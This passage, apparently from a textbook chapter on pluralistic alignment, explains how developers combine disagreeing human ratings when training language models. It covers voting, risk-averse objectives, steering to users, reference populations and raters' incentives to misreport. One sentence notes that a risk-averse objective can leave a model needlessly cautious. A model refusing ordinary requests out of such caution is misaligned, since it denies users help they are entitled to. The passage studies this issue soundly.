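| Safety dispute | Use a risk-averse objective | Raters object to the tone of a response, not to any danger |
| Contested values | Set out the main positions | People converge after learning the same facts |
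| Simulation of a population | Match measured shares | The same people often change their answers |

On factual questions, combining raters' votes can remove errors. If each rater is independently right 70% of the time, a majority vote among 3 raters is right 78% of the time, and among 25 about 98%. Majority voting works well against careless mistakes, though it did poorly in the toxicity experiment. It fails when raters share a misconception, because their errors are no longer independent, and the developer then needs evidence from outside the ratings.

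A factual question can also have more than one correct answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A developer who treated either date as rater error would train the model to omit a legitimate reading. A good answer can explain both dates in a sentence. If each interpretation needs its own long answer, a clarifying question is better, although automated judges tend to undervalue such questions.

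Chua and colleagues studied how often a prompt has several acceptable responses. They gave Malaysian participants three responses to each of 107 prompts about local issues, and three people judged whether each response was acceptable. At least two responses had majority support on 79% of the prompts. The response type that won least often won on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73. Choosing a single winner therefore hid how widely people accepted the alternatives.

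Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had done so at random, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support, so the 79% figure doesn't show that each accepted response represented a distinct point of view. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, and some describe coherent local or practical grounds for accepting a response that didn't win. The study had only 20 participants and no trained model, so it shows what single-choice data can leave out but not how a policy would behave.

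On matters of taste, varied answers are more useful to a user who wants several ideas than to one who wants a single answer. Raters' earlier choices can show whether they disagree because of taste. If a rater's past preferences don't predict their next one, the disagreement may be mostly noise.

Randomising is a poor response to disagreement about safety. If a policy gives dangerous instructions 5% of the time, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting them at least once. A risk-averse objective can make the policy avoid such instructions consistently if the reward model predicts disagreement about them. It won't help if all the raters overlook the danger, or if the people who would be harmed are absent from the data. It can also make a model needlessly cautious when raters disagree about how a refusal is phrased rather than whether the request is dangerous.

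Matching also works badly for contested values in ordinary conversation. If a population is evenly divided on a policy and the chatbot argues for a randomly chosen side, each user gets a one-sided answer and may not know that others got the opposite one. An Overton response presents both sides to every user.

A model used to simulate a survey mainly needs to predict the distribution of answers accurately, but it can have a low average error and still miss a view entirely. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which people choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, yet the model gives no probability to an answer that one person in ten would choose. Developers may want to keep such a model separate from their general chatbot, since survey training can make creative writing worse.

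A single model can apply different rules. The policy trained by Liu and colleagues, for example, takes the desired risk level as an input. They found that feeding this level directly into some of the model's parameters controlled its behaviour more reliably than writing it in the prompt. A developer could choose strong risk aversion for medical questions and weak for stories, but would still need a reliable way to classify prompts.

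### Steering to the individual user

If the system knows what a user wants, it can give them their favourite answer, and everyone in the Schrödinger example scores it 9. The difficulty is learning the preference without asking each time. Suppose the system guesses correctly with probability $q$ for both kinds of user. Then the mean score is

$$9q + 2.6(1-q)$$

Steering with 90% accuracy gives a mean score of 8.36, slightly above the 8 points from asking. Asking is better if accuracy is below about 84%. Steering is better than C for both groups once accuracy exceeds about 57%, although each wrong guess still gives someone an answer they score 2 or 3.

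Guessing a user's preferences from a demographic label may not be accurate enough. When Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within groups such as women or conservatives, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A user's own past choices are more direct evidence, but using them requires the system to store information about the user. Preferences can also depend on the occasion. For example, a physicist who usually wants detail may want a short answer when reading on a phone.

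A change in the model's answers also doesn't prove that the steering is accurate. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring whether the answers move closer to those of real people:

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_{s=g}, P_H^g)$$

Here $P_H^g$ is the distribution of answers from people in group $g$, $P_0$ is the model's default distribution, $P_{s=g}$ is its distribution when steered to the group, and $D$ is a measure of distance. Suppose 60% of physics students want detail and a chatbot gives it 40% of the time by default. When told that the user is a physics student, it gives detail every time. The total variation distance from the students' preferences rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so $\Delta_g$ is −0.2. The chatbot responds to the label by applying a stereotype, which makes it match the group less accurately.

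Researchers disagree about whether serving individuals in this way counts as pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate goal, because predicting one user's preference doesn't show that a system represents disagreement in a population. The distinction matters for contested questions, because a chatbot that adapts its political arguments to each user may stop them from encountering views they disagree with. Adapting the length of its explanations, by contrast, saves them time. Steering is therefore easier to justify for taste than for values, unless the user asks for a particular perspective.

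### Whose preferences define the target

When the system can't identify the user's preference, the result depends on the reference population, but some rules are more sensitive to it than others. Let $p$ be the share of Schrödinger users who want a short answer. Maximising the mean selects B if $p$ is below 50%, C if it is between 50% and 57%, and A if it is above 57%. The true share is 60%, close enough to the second boundary that a slightly different sample of users could lead the rule to select C.

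Matching responds more gradually. If $p$ falls from 60% to 56%, A's share of the answers also falls by 4 points. The equalising mixture doesn't change, because it depends on which groups the developer recognises and how their scores compare, not on the groups' sizes.

The reference population could be the hired raters, the product's current users, a country's public, or the people a response affects. These choices can lead to opposite conclusions. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported continued privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) and 48% favoured equal treatment across race and religion. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. A model that matched the national figures would misrepresent both groups.

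The choice of raters also affects training. Ali and colleagues found that models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic responses than models trained on men's, by 0.035 on the scale used above. They recommend that developers regularly check which groups dominate their data. In this experiment, the raters' gender had a much smaller effect than the treatment of disagreement, where the gap between keeping every rating and taking the majority was 0.084.

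For hateful content, Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting raters from the communities that the posts target. This gives the people most affected more influence but also exposes them to repeated abuse. The researchers say participation should be optional and fairly paid, with warnings and mental health support. They also caution against treating any recruit as a spokesperson for a whole community.

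Recruiting a broader range of raters can't recover a view that the candidate responses don't include, because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, people can't choose an option they aren't shown. If raters in the Schrödinger example saw only A and C, the 40% who want detail would choose C, and the developer would have no evidence that they would have preferred B. Developers therefore decide part of the outcome when they choose which responses raters see.

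### The incentive to misreport

Raters who understand how a developer will use their choices may also have a reason to lie. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer this from their proof that ordinary reward models rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule under which voters can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

In the Schrödinger example, honest comparisons give average win rates of 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B. If every detail user falsely claims to prefer C to B, C wins all its comparisons with B and its average win rate rises to 70%, which puts it ahead of A. The detail users then get an answer they score 6 instead of 2. This works as long as more than half of them make the false claim.

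Short-answer users could respond by claiming to prefer B to C. If the detail users are also lying, this puts A back in first place. But if the detail users are honest, B's average win rate rises to 70% and B wins, which is the worst result for the short-answer users. Once both groups try to outguess each other, the developer can no longer infer their preferences from the data.

The equalising mixture gives users a different incentive, to appear badly off. If detail users scored A at 0 instead of 2, A's share would fall from 46% to 40%. Their true average score would rise from 5.77 to 6.2, and the short-answer users' average would fall to 5.4. Matching avoids this problem when there are only two answers. Asking users what they want also avoids it, because each user's reply affects only their own answer.

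Siththaranjan and colleagues show that raters can have an incentive to lie, but they don't show that raters act on it. Paid raters who never use the chatbot have little to gain from lying. The danger is probably greater when a developer trains on feedback from its own users, because a group of users could coordinate their ratings to change answers they care about. Asking people to rate the same responses again would not expose such a group, because false ratings given consistently look the same as real preferences.
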